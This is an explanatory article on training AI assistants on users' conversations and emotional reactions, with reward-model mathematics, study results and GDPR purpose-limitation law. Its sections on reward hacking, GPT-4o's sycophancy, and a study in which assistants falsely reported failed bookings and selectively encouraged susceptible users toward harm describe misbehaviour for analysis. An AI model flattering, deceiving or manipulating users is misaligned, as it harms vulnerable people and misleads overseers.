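# Training AI on users' conversations and emotional reactions: consent and purpose limits

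## From a conversation to a training signal: the basic facts and three test cases

Training on user conversations means that the developer of an AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, reuses what people have written or said to the assistant to build its next version. Some of that material is emotional. People swear at a wrong answer, thank the assistant for a good one, and tell it about illnesses and quarrels, and developers can treat these reactions as evidence of how well the assistant replied. The practice affects many people, since about half of American adults have used an AI tool, according to a Pew Research Center study cited in ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026).

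Laws on whether developers may reuse conversations in this way differ between the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, China and South Korea. There is also the moral question of whether developers should do so. The legal and moral answers both depend on what happens to a message after the user sends it.

### From the chat window to the model

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives an ordinary example of such a message. A user who has received a chart from an assistant writes back, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" The app sends this message to the developer's servers. The model there receives it with the earlier turns, because the message alone doesn't identify the plot, and generates a reply. The developer keeps the exchange in a log. Besides the words, a log may hold a rating, the model's settings, or a record of what the user did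 with the reply. For example, Cursor, which makes a code editor with its own AI model, Composer, tracks whether the code Composer writes stays in the user's project (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*).

Companies train on only some of the conversations they log, depending partly on the user's settings. OpenAI may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. When a user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may also train on the whole conversation around the rated reply, and Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for training?*. Anthropic may also use conversations that its systems flag for safety review, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*. Outsiders can see little beyond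 such statements. Jennifer King, who studies privacy at Stanford University, told ABC News that the public does not know what companies remove from the data or how they try to clean it.

Developers describe some of the cleaning. Anthropic separates chats from the user's ID and filters or obscures sensitive data. OpenAI uses a model called Privacy Filter to replace certain kinds of text with placeholders. Its listed targets are personal identifiers, contact details, addresses, private dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Illness and feelings are not on the list, so a sentence like "I have depression" would presumably pass through unchanged. OpenAI says the filter can also fail on its targets, missing uncommon identifiers and masking too little when it has little context (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*).

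Some conversations then reach human readers. The journalist Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and to rate and criticise the replies. The contractors do not see usernames, but they can see a summary of the chatbot's "memories" of the user. Constantin adds that this summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. OpenAI acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through, and Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

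A language model first learns from bulk text by predicting the next word. In an example from OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the model has to complete the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Training adjusts the model's parameters, the large set of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour through examples and rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps. The company first trains the model on good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, the training process scores them, and an update makes higher-scoring replies more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. Each score is a training signal, which is any measurement used to determine which outputs training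 should make more or less likely. OpenAI combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the weight of each affects how the finished model behaves.

During reinforcement learning, the model writes new replies that no user has seen, so there are no user reactions to score them by. Developers instead get the score from a reward model, a separate model that learns from past ratings to predict how good a reply is. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that researchers at Meta built from the hearts people put on replies in the company's chatbot. They assembled a million records, each containing up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and a 1 if the user gave a heart or a 0 if not. The records include the conversation because the rating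 can't be interpreted without it.

Other methods learn directly from the user's next message, without a rating or a reward model, as Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) show in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. The cycle from collecting user interactions to releasing an updated model can also be short. At Cursor, it takes about five hours.

After training, a conversation remains in the model only as a small change to its parameters. OpenAI states that its models do not store copies of the sentences they learn from. It also removes duplicates from the training data to reduce the risk that a model will repeat them, which would be unnecessary if models could never reproduce training text.

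### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a rating the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a heart, or an answer to a survey. It is fairly easy to interpret but scarce. In Meta's chatbot, about one message in a thousand receives a heart.

Implicit feedback is evidence about a reply's quality that a developer draws from what the user does or writes next. For example, the request to label the axis implies that the first chart fell short. Liu and colleagues use an existing scheme that sorts such messages into praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out that the answer is wrong, pointing this out and saying how to correct it, and asking for something missing. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of the user's messages later in a conversation contained feedback. Praise was rare. Users' behavior can also serve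 as implicit feedback. Han and colleagues mention whether the user continues the conversation and whether they return the next day.

An emotional reaction is explicit or implicit feedback that expresses a feeling, such as thanks, anger, distress or affection. Cursing at a bad answer is implicit feedback. A heart is explicit because the user presses it deliberately, although Han and colleagues call it an implicit signal.

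Detecting such reactions can be very simple. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that leaked code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, contains a function that appears to search prompts for profanity, insults and phrases such as "this sucks", and to log that the user was negative. The function matches patterns of characters and uses no AI. Recognizing the full variety of feedback is harder. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to mark each message in the conversations they studied as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither, it was right about 55% of the time. Newer models probably do better, but some of the errors come from messages that can be ambiguous to human readers too.

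### Four uses of the same log

The most obvious use of a log is to answer the user. The assistant needs the earlier turns to interpret the next one, and a memory feature may carry facts from one conversation into another. Neither use changes the assistant for other people.

A developer can also use logs to find and fix faults. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the leaked code, told Scientific American that the frustration flag in Claude Code is a "product health metric" that does not alter the model's replies; it lets the company see whether frustration rises or falls from one release to the next. In April 2025, after an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o model sycophantic, or too eager to please and agree, staff monitored early use and user feedback for two days, saw that the model was not behaving as they intended, and withdrew the update. Such work often requires only counts,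 such as the number of complaints before and after a release, so a company does not necessarily need to train anything on the text of the complaints.

Making the model behave better, which researchers call alignment, usually involves training on conversations or on people's judgments of them. In the internal documents Cox saw, contractors rate replies to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and stop it from presenting itself as human, so one user's conversation helps shape the assistant for everyone else.

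Another use is commercial, to keep people coming back or to sell advertising. Meta's researchers chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. New users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. A company would go further if it used what someone has said to decide which advertisements to show them. OpenAI says in its *Data Controls FAQ* that it does not use training data to personalise advertisements to individuals, and that it keeps the controls for advertising separate from those for training.

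These uses are easier to separate in principle than inside a company. Meta's heart both measures whether people liked a reply and predicts whether they will return, and a model that learns to earn hearts learns from both. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, told Scientific American that how a company uses a signal like the frustration flag is a separate question from how the company detects it. A flag now used to chart product health could later help train a reward model, and the user would notice no difference in the chat window.

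### How the GDPR is built

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A log without a name can still qualify if its contents point to someone. Most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and a data protection authority in each country enforces them. The controller must collect data for stated purposes and tell people what they are. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that this duty to inform applies when the controller collects the data, whether or not a later recipient could identify anyone, as Constantin reports in connection with OpenAI's contractors. Every use also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. These include consent and legitimate interest, which allows necessary processing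 without consent unless the person's interests outweigh the controller's. OpenAI names legitimate interest as its basis for using the personal information in its training data. Article 9 adds stricter conditions for special categories of sensitive data, including health, sex life, religion and political opinions. Controllers usually meet those conditions by obtaining explicit consent, which the person expressly states for a specified use.

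### Three test conversations

Three invented conversations show how much can depend on the details.

In conversation A, a programmer asks an assistant to fix a piece of code, and the code that comes back crashes. The programmer swears at the assistant, pastes in the error message, receives a second version, writes "perfect, thanks" and closes the window. A developer could extract a negative label for the first reply and a positive one for the second, or a single judgment that the second was better. The error message is more informative than the swearing because it identifies what went wrong. The thanks may provide very little information. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) describes a method that turns users' replies into rules for better answers, and its instructions allow for no rule when a user is satisfied but suggests nothing. The programmer may also have been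 polite while giving up. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) advises abstaining rather than guessing when a reaction is unclear. Whether the second version stayed in the project would be better evidence of its quality than the word "perfect".

In conversation B, a person tells the assistant that a doctor has just diagnosed them with depression, and asks how to get through the working week. The assistant replies with a brisk list of tips about sleep and exercise. The person writes that this hurt, and that the reply made it sound as if they weren't trying. The next reply is slower and kinder, and the person says it is the first thing that has comforted them in days. This exchange is useful to a developer because it contains two replies to the same person in the same situation, with a clear statement of which one helped. The diagnosis is part of what makes it useful. If the developer deletes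 it, the record shows only that someone preferred a gentle answer to a list, which is a much weaker lesson and quite possibly a wrong one for the programmer in conversation A. The developer could also use the exchange to store a memory that this user has depression, or as evidence about which tone brings a distressed person back the next evening.

In conversation C, a user in voice mode reads out a friend's private messages about trouble in her marriage and asks how to reply. Partway through, the user begins to cry. If the developer keeps only a transcript, the crying may not appear in it, and the conversation will look like a calm request for advice. If the developer keeps the audio, software could label the sobs and the breaks in the voice as distress. That label would be a poor signal for training the assistant against its previous reply, since the user is probably crying about the friend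 and not about anything the assistant said. The log also contains the words of the friend, who wrote them to the user, may never have opened the assistant, and has no setting there to change. If the user taps thumbs-up at the end because the advice was good, the rated conversation includes the friend's messages.

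## How a reaction becomes a reward, and what the model learns from it

If the user in conversation C taps thumbs-up, the developer learns that one person liked one reply. To train on such ratings, the developer needs a reward model that can score any reply. Han and colleagues built and used one based on users' heart reactions to replies from Meta's chatbot, in a method they call Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback. The method has four steps, and the developer's choices at each step affect how the finished model behaves.

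### From a heart to a reward

The developer first chooses a reaction. Han and colleagues wanted one that was common enough to train on, easy to read as good or bad, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They had no direct measure of satisfaction, so they used retention as a proxy. Hearts were associated with 8% higher odds of staying, thumbs-up with 5% higher odds, and thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who enjoy talking to an AI may give more hearts and come back more often, whatever the replies are like.

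The second step is to train the reward model, which Han and colleagues define as an estimate of a probability:

P[Love] = Pr(heart | conversation, reply)

The bar means "given". The team took a small language model, Llama 3 8B, and replaced its output layer with one that produces a single number, p. For each record, training reduces the error

loss = −[s · log p + (1 − s) · log(1 − p)]

where s is 1 if the user gave a heart and 0 if not. With a heart, the loss is small when p is close to 1. Without one, it is small when p is close to 0. Hearts are so rare that a model could keep its error low by never predicting one, and the team raised their share of the training records to 10%, about a hundred times the real rate. The scores therefore run well above the true probabilities. They averaged 0.022 for a chatbot whose users gave hearts to about 0.1% of its replies.

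Most reward models learn from pairs of replies to the same prompt, whereas each heart belongs to a different conversation. This makes it harder to tell whether the user was reacting to the reply or to something earlier. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by splitting up the pairs in a public dataset, and accuracy dropped by only about 3%. Given one reply with a heart and one without, their finished model scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely put a heart on a refusal.

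In the third step, the developer combines this score with others. The simplest way is a weighted sum:

R = w(help) · helpfulness + w(safe) · safety + w(heart) · P[Love]

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a short story, and the model can write a candid reply or a flattering one. The candid reply scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.02 for hearts. The flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.10. Both are equally safe, so safety drops out, and the weight on helpfulness is 1. With a weight of w on hearts, the totals are:

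candid: 0.8 + 0.02w

flattering: 0.7 + 0.10w

The flattering reply scores higher when 0.08w is greater than 0.1, or when w exceeds 1.25. At a weight of 1, the candid reply leads by 0.82 to 0.80, and at a weight of 2 it trails by 0.84 to 0.90. A developer could exceed this threshold without deciding to reward flattery. The threshold is lower if the helpfulness model detects empty praise less reliably. If it gives the flattering reply 0.75, any weight above 0.625 is enough.

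Meta's weights were 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts. These can't be compared with the 1.25 here, partly because the reward models use different scales. Han and colleagues paired each reward with its own set of prompts, so no reply was scored on all three at once. The objectives still competed because they all updated the same model parameters.

The last step is the policy update, "policy" being the usual term for the model in training. For each prompt, Meta's model wrote four replies, the reward model scored them, and training made the best one more likely. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its starting point. In general form, the aim is to maximise

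average R − β · KL(π, π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the copy it started from, KL measures how far apart their probabilities for the same replies are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the flattering reply has the highest score of the four, the update makes that reply, and similar ones to other people, more likely.

### What Meta's chatbot learned

Han and colleagues trained three versions that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and randomly assigned each user to one. Each version answered about a million prompts. Meta's internal review board judged the study to pose minimal risk, and the team analysed de-identified conversations under the platform's terms of service.

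| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that received a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The strongest version earned 28% more hearts, or 28 more per 100,000 replies. The gain for the middle version is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may have sent many. The helpfulness score fell by 16% in the strongest version, and both versions trained on hearts gave slightly more unsafe replies, although the paper's introduction describes helpfulness and safety as maintained.

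Most of the visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The model also learned to say goodbye. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely to receive a heart in the training data. The strongest version sometimes answered gibberish with one farewell after another. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a surface feature instead of the quality the reward was meant to measure.

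Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, a user says their day is going badly. The reply with the lower heart score ends with "What's on your mind?" The higher-scoring reply omits that question, adds that tough times are temporary, and introduces a list of resources. The person in conversation B, who was hurt by a brisk list of tips, might well have preferred the lower-scoring reply. A reward model trained on everyone's hearts learns which replies earn hearts on average, and most hearts come from people who, unlike this person, don't have a new diagnosis.

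A later Meta project used reactions more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with engagement as the stated goal. The team built models to predict five user signals: continuing the chat within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, and written feedback. The data stayed noisy despite extensive filtering. The team ultimately used only the continuation and thumbs-up signals, and only to help select example replies for training. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies. Nie and colleagues call the effective use of user signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

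Seven of the eight versions they released to the public raised engagement in week-long tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the characters, and 19.4% in depth, which reflects how much active users engaged with them. Version 12 reduced depth by 2.9% with real users, even though a reward model trained on user traffic preferred its replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time. A reward model trained on internal conversations preferred them only 43.7% of the time. Version 12 also used emojis much more. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that the model is exploiting errors in the reward model. Since annotators supplied the main reward here, over-optimisation is evidently a risk with any learned reward, not only one based on hearts.

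### Learning from complaints

A heart reaction carries very little information, while a written one can explain what was wrong with a reply. Earlier researchers used only part of the information in written reactions. Pang and colleagues (2023) used simple proxies for satisfaction, such as the length of the user's next message. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) had a language model find praise and complaints in chat logs, then trained models towards the praised replies and away from the criticised ones.

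When Liu and colleagues retested this second approach, the results were mixed. With chats from LMSYS, a site where people compare chatbots, the score of a small model called Vicuna fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users. Part of the problem was that some users had talked a model into answering a harmful request and then thanked it, so a developer who rewards every thank-you also rewards those answers. In the LMSYS data, the prompts that led to praise were on average of lower quality than the rest, but in WildChat, a collection of everyday ChatGPT conversations, they were of higher quality. How useful a thank-you is as evidence can therefore depend on the product.

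Two methods from 2025 learn mainly from complaints. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, call theirs RLHI, for Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. They sorted the user messages in WildChat and found that 26.5% tried again with some feedback, while only 1.25% were praise. In one version of RLHI, the model rewrites its unsatisfactory reply with the user's complaint in view, and training treats the rewrite as better than the original. It does this with direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which needs no separate reward model for the update:

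loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here x is the conversation so far, y⁺ the preferred reply and y⁻ the rejected one, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the model's probability of y⁺ rises relative to that of y⁻, with both measured against the starting copy. In conversation B, x would be the message containing the diagnosis, y⁻ the brisk list, and y⁺ a gentler rewrite. RLHI also adds a "persona" to x, a summary of the user's preferences drawn from their past conversations.

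To test the method, Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and had OpenAI's o3 model compare its replies with ChatGPT's original ones, based partly on what each user seemed to like. The untrained model won 32.5% of comparisons and the trained one 52.0%. A version that rewrote its replies without seeing the complaints reached 46.3%, so the complaints account for about 6 of the 20 points gained. On AlpacaEval 2, a general test of following instructions, the complaints added half a point, from 34.7% to 35.2%.

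In the second version of RLHI, the model writes 64 replies to a request, and a reward model scores them using the user's persona. Adding the persona raised the win rate for personalisation from 52.7% to 61.0%, but the AlpacaEval result only from 77.0% to 77.9%. Jin and colleagues also report that rewrites based on real users' complaints gave a gain of 23.4 points when reward models first filtered the data, but only 2.5 points without filtering. The paper's gain in mathematical and scientific reasoning, from 26.5% to 31.8%, came from simulated users who pointed out wrong steps.

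*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds pairs of rejected and preferred replies from 88,920 WildChat conversations, of which GPT-4 had labelled 12% as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction. The rejected reply is the one the user complained about. The preferred reply is a new one, rather than a rewrite of the original, and comes from the model in training, which is given the complaint and an instruction to improve. The method assumes that the new reply is better without checking. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the WildBench score rose from 55.1 to 58.4, and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 36.7% to 48.8%. When corrected for reply length, the best win rate was 47.5%, up from 43.6%.

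A rival method that used praised replies as the preferred examples made the models worse, lowering the smaller one's WildBench score from 48.7 to 37.9. This supports the focus on complaints. But Wang and colleagues also applied DRIFT to a dataset in which GPT-4 rather than users had rated the replies. The larger model scored 59.3, slightly higher than with real users' dissatisfaction, and the smaller one scored 50.9, slightly lower than the 51.7 it reached with real users' dissatisfaction. The datasets differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but much of the benefit seems to come from the training method and would be available without users' complaints.

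### Is the feedback noisy, or are the judges wrong?

Liu and colleagues directly tested whether the content of a complaint helps. They asked GPT-4o-mini to rewrite criticised replies, using either the original request alone or the request and the complaint, and had a reward model compare the results. On the LMSYS data, the rewrite that used the complaint won 48% of the time when the reward model was also given the complaint, and 19% when it was not.

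Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral 7B, on 20,000 conversations at a time. With the WildChat data, using the content of complaints raised Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, from 6.38 to 6.86. On the harder WildBench, it lowered Vicuna's score from 28.0 to 23.4 and Mistral 7B's from 51.7 to 31.8. The researchers suggest that models trained on complaints learn to guess at unspoken wishes, which helps when requests are vague but hurts when instructions are clear.

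Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the judges instead. They created 2,000 faulty answers by planting known errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential detail. They asked models to improve the faulty answers with and without feedback, and a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether the error was gone. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. On 1,000 real complaints, feedback raised its rate from 70% to 89%, and that of the much smaller Qwen3-8B from 26% to 53%.

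They then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of two revisions was better overall, one written with feedback and one without, but did not show it the feedback. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions of the planted faults, it chose the one written without feedback 37.8% of the time and the one written with feedback 27.2%, with the rest ties. In cases where only the revision written with feedback fixed the fault, the judge chose that revision 54.6% of the time for planted faults and 34% for real complaints. It tended to favour stylistic changes and miss substantive corrections. Models seem to have trouble recognising the faults they cannot fix unaided. If so, user feedback contains information that a developer could not get by having one model grade another.

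The result for planted faults is convincing because the researchers knew what was wrong. The result for real complaints is weaker because the test was whether a revision had dealt with the complaint, which is easier to pass for a model that has read it. Human checkers agreed closely with the automatic verdicts on planted faults (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but much less closely on real complaints (0.24). Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train a model. They expect the benefit to carry over to training, but a complaint that improves one answer may not improve a model trained on it.

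Their criticism weakens Liu and colleagues' 48% and 19% figures, since a reward model produced them. It is less clear whether the criticism explains the training results. GPT-4 scored both benchmarks, and after training on complaints, the scores were higher on one and lower on the other. GPT-4 may have missed real improvements on the harder questions. A fair test would be to train a model on complaints and then check its answers against known faults.

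Both groups may also be partly right, because many complaints are personal. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The correction is useful for this user, but a model trained on it might give vegan recipes to everyone. The researchers used a model to sort real complaints, and it classified only 47.9% as applying to all users with the same question. They left out the rest, whereas Liu and colleagues did not sort complaints this way.

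A smaller test with planted faults compared bare objections with more informative feedback. Qwen3-8B fixed 49% of answers with no feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong, and 81% when told how to fix it. The bare objection helped somewhat, but a developer who kept the error message in conversation A and deleted the swearing would probably lose little useful information.

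### When approval becomes the goal

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o resembles the invented case of the candid and the flattering reply. OpenAI already used ratings to shape the model, and the update added a further reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable replies, so the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

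By OpenAI's account, the new model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The checks before release did not catch this. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Asking more users for ratings would probably not have helped, since the model had learned to do well on that measure.

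It is unclear how much the ratings were to blame. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the account includes no comparison with a version trained without the ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That may be difficult because, as Han and colleagues warn, very long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from a single reply. A person may also keep returning to an assistant that is bad for them.

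Removing users' ratings would not remove sycophancy either. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier research on a public Anthropic dataset of human preferences. In that dataset, a reply's agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of whether people chose it. Researchers disagree about whether models are already sycophantic before they learn from human preferences.

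A model might also learn to treat some users differently from others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama 3 8B over several rounds on ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. In one setting, a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, and the assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings for encouragement. The assistant learned to encourage them within a few rounds, although it had started with safety training.

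The researchers then made only some of the users respond well to encouragement. Even when these were 2% of users, the assistant learned to recognise and encourage them while giving the others sensible advice. Adding safety data or filtering out bad conversations helped only partly, and sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed nothing wrong.

This experiment shows that such targeting can happen, but not how often. The model was small, the users were artificial, and the background text implied that the susceptible ones were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Real cues would be less obvious, though a statement like the one in conversation B, that a doctor has just diagnosed depression, is not very subtle either. Developers would struggle to notice the problem because average satisfaction scores and spot checks will look fine if 98% of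 users get good advice.

### The goals that reactions serve

The case for training on reactions is strongest when the goal is a more likeable or engaging assistant. Meta's 28% increase in hearts came from a randomised test with real users, and reactions are the most direct measure of what people enjoy. The side effects are also best documented for this goal. A company that wants engagement has a clear commercial reason to use hearts and thumbs, but it cannot assume that this training also makes the assistant more useful, because the helpfulness score in Meta's test fell as hearts rose.

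Adapting an assistant to one person needs more personal data than the other uses, because it depends on a long record of what that person has said. It does not require training a shared model on that record, because a persona can be added to the user's next request instead. In RLHI, doing this raised the win rate for personalisation from 54.6% to 62.5% for the model trained on complaints, which is a substantial gain.

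The content of a user's complaint is usually the useful part for correcting mistakes. It clearly helps a model revise its current answer, but the evidence that training on it produces a better next model is weaker. Where researchers included a comparison without user feedback, the extra gain from feedback on general tasks was small or even negative. Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the results may differ for the much larger models that companies now release. For programming, there are alternatives to user reactions that don't depend on anyone's mood, such as whether the code runs.

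Reactions are least reliable as a guide to whether an assistant is honest or good for the people who use it. They can still serve as a warning, since OpenAI's monitoring after the GPT-4o release included user feedback, but someone then has to read the replies and decide what went wrong. Conversation B is the hard case because the second reply was better for its effect on the person's feelings, and no error message or test could replace the person's own account of that effect. None of these studies compared a model trained with such statements to one trained without them, so we don't know how much a developer would lose by leaving them out.

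## Purpose limitation: is training a new purpose?

The person in conversation B mentioned a diagnosis because they wanted help getting through the working week. A developer who trains on that message also uses it to build a product for other people. Under the GDPR, whether this is a change of purpose depends on the purposes the developer stated when it collected the message. If the purpose has changed, the developer usually has to show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one.

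### Two demands in one rule

Article 5(1)(b) requires controllers to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". They may later use the data for other things, but not "in a manner that is incompatible with" the original purposes. Lawyers call this rule purpose limitation.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained both demands in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), a case about a Hungarian internet provider. The controller must identify its purposes by the time it collects the data, and state them clearly. The demand about later use rules out only incompatible purposes, not every new one. The CJEU applies the term "further processing" to anything a controller does with the data after collection, including copying records into a second database, though the term usually means using data for a new purpose.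 Compatibility matters only if the purpose has changed.

A controller can skip the compatibility test if the person consents to the new use, or if an EU or national law that meets certain conditions provides for it. Otherwise it has to weigh the factors in Article 6(4).

### Is "improving our services" specific enough?

A company can keep its options open by describing its purpose broadly. "Improving our services" could cover fixing a crash, training a reward model on users' heart reactions, and finding out which tone keeps people chatting. In joint guidance from 2013, Europe's data protection authorities gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague without more detail. People should be able to tell from the description which uses it covers. The authorities expected less detail from a local shop than from a large online retailer that profiles its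 customers, and an AI company with millions of users is closer to the retailer.

France's data protection authority, CNIL, has applied the rule to AI. It rejects "Development and improvement of an AI system" as a purpose because the phrase identifies neither the type of system nor what it will be able to do. The developer of a general-purpose model has to state both. For example, CNIL accepts the description of a large language model that can answer questions, write text and code, translate, summarise and analyse feelings. According to the law firm Baker Botts, CNIL's guidance also covers systems that learn from usage data, which would include a chatbot trained on its own logs.

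CNIL's standard has a gap, however, because people cannot learn from a list of capabilities which data will train the model, or how. A developer could publish CNIL's example almost word for word without telling users that their thanks or anger might become a training signal.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) set out its emerging thinking in a consultation paper, *Generative AI second call for evidence*. It wants people whose data train a model to understand why and how the developer uses those data. The ICO expects a developer with a very broad purpose, such as developing a generative AI model, to have trouble showing why it needs particular types of personal data. By this standard, a company that trains on emotional reactions should be able to explain what it uses them for. The ICO accepts that purposes are harder to define early in a model's development, but it still expects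 developers to consider what the model might do and how it might be deployed.

In *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from July, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, recommends that developers of general-purpose models indicate whether their objective is commercial, public or scientific. The recommendation concerns legitimate interest, and the draft covers data from outside sources, not a company's own records. Stating the objective would be just as helpful in a chatbot's privacy notice, because users cannot tell from the word "improving" whether the aim is accuracy or revenue.

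None of this guidance binds a court, but all of it suggests that "improving our services" is probably too vague on its own to cover training. A company would have a stronger case if it wrote, for example, that it trains the language model behind the assistant on users' messages and ratings to correct wrong answers. That wording would not permit the company to train the model to prolong conversations.

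### Training announced first, and training decided later

If the developer clearly announces training before the chat begins, training is one of the original purposes. A controller can collect data for several purposes at once, as the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) confirm for research. There is then no change of purpose to assess, and the remaining questions concern the legal basis, fairness and sensitive data.

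A sentence deep in a privacy policy may not establish training as an original purpose. The 2013 guidance favours considering how people would reasonably understand a purpose in context, not only its wording. It warns that a carefully drafted notice cannot legitimise surprising uses. A line next to the text box, where people see it before they type, is much better evidence that training was an original purpose.

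A new privacy policy cannot change the purpose of messages already collected, because the controller has to fix its purposes by the time of collection. Suppose a company has for two years used its chatbot conversations only to answer users, and announces in June that it will train on conversations. Chats that begin after the announcement fall under the new purpose. Training on earlier chats requires consent, a suitable law or a successful compatibility test, so the company has to keep the two groups apart.

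If a company said it would flag users' frustration only to measure product health, feeding those flags into a reward model is a new purpose. Reusing a training dataset for another model can raise the same issue, and the ICO expects developers to check whether the reuse is compatible with the reason they collected the data. It treats what people reasonably expected when the processing began as a key factor. It thinks the assessment may be easier for organisations that deal directly with the people concerned, as chatbot companies do.

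A reuse that passes the compatibility test may still be unlawful. Recital 50, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, suggests that a compatible use needs no separate legal basis, but the EDPB still expects the controller to check that the original basis suits the new use. For instance, consent to one use may not extend to another. A company also cannot make an incompatible use lawful by claiming a legitimate interest in it.

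### A test database in Hungary

The best legal argument for training on old logs comes from the Digi case. In April 2018, after a server fault, Digi copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a test database and did not delete the copy afterwards. In September 2019 an ethical hacker told the company he had accessed data on about 322,000 people, and sent a line from the test database as proof. The Hungarian authority fined Digi 100 million forints, about €248,000. It found that the failure to delete the database had directly allowed the breach, according to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*.

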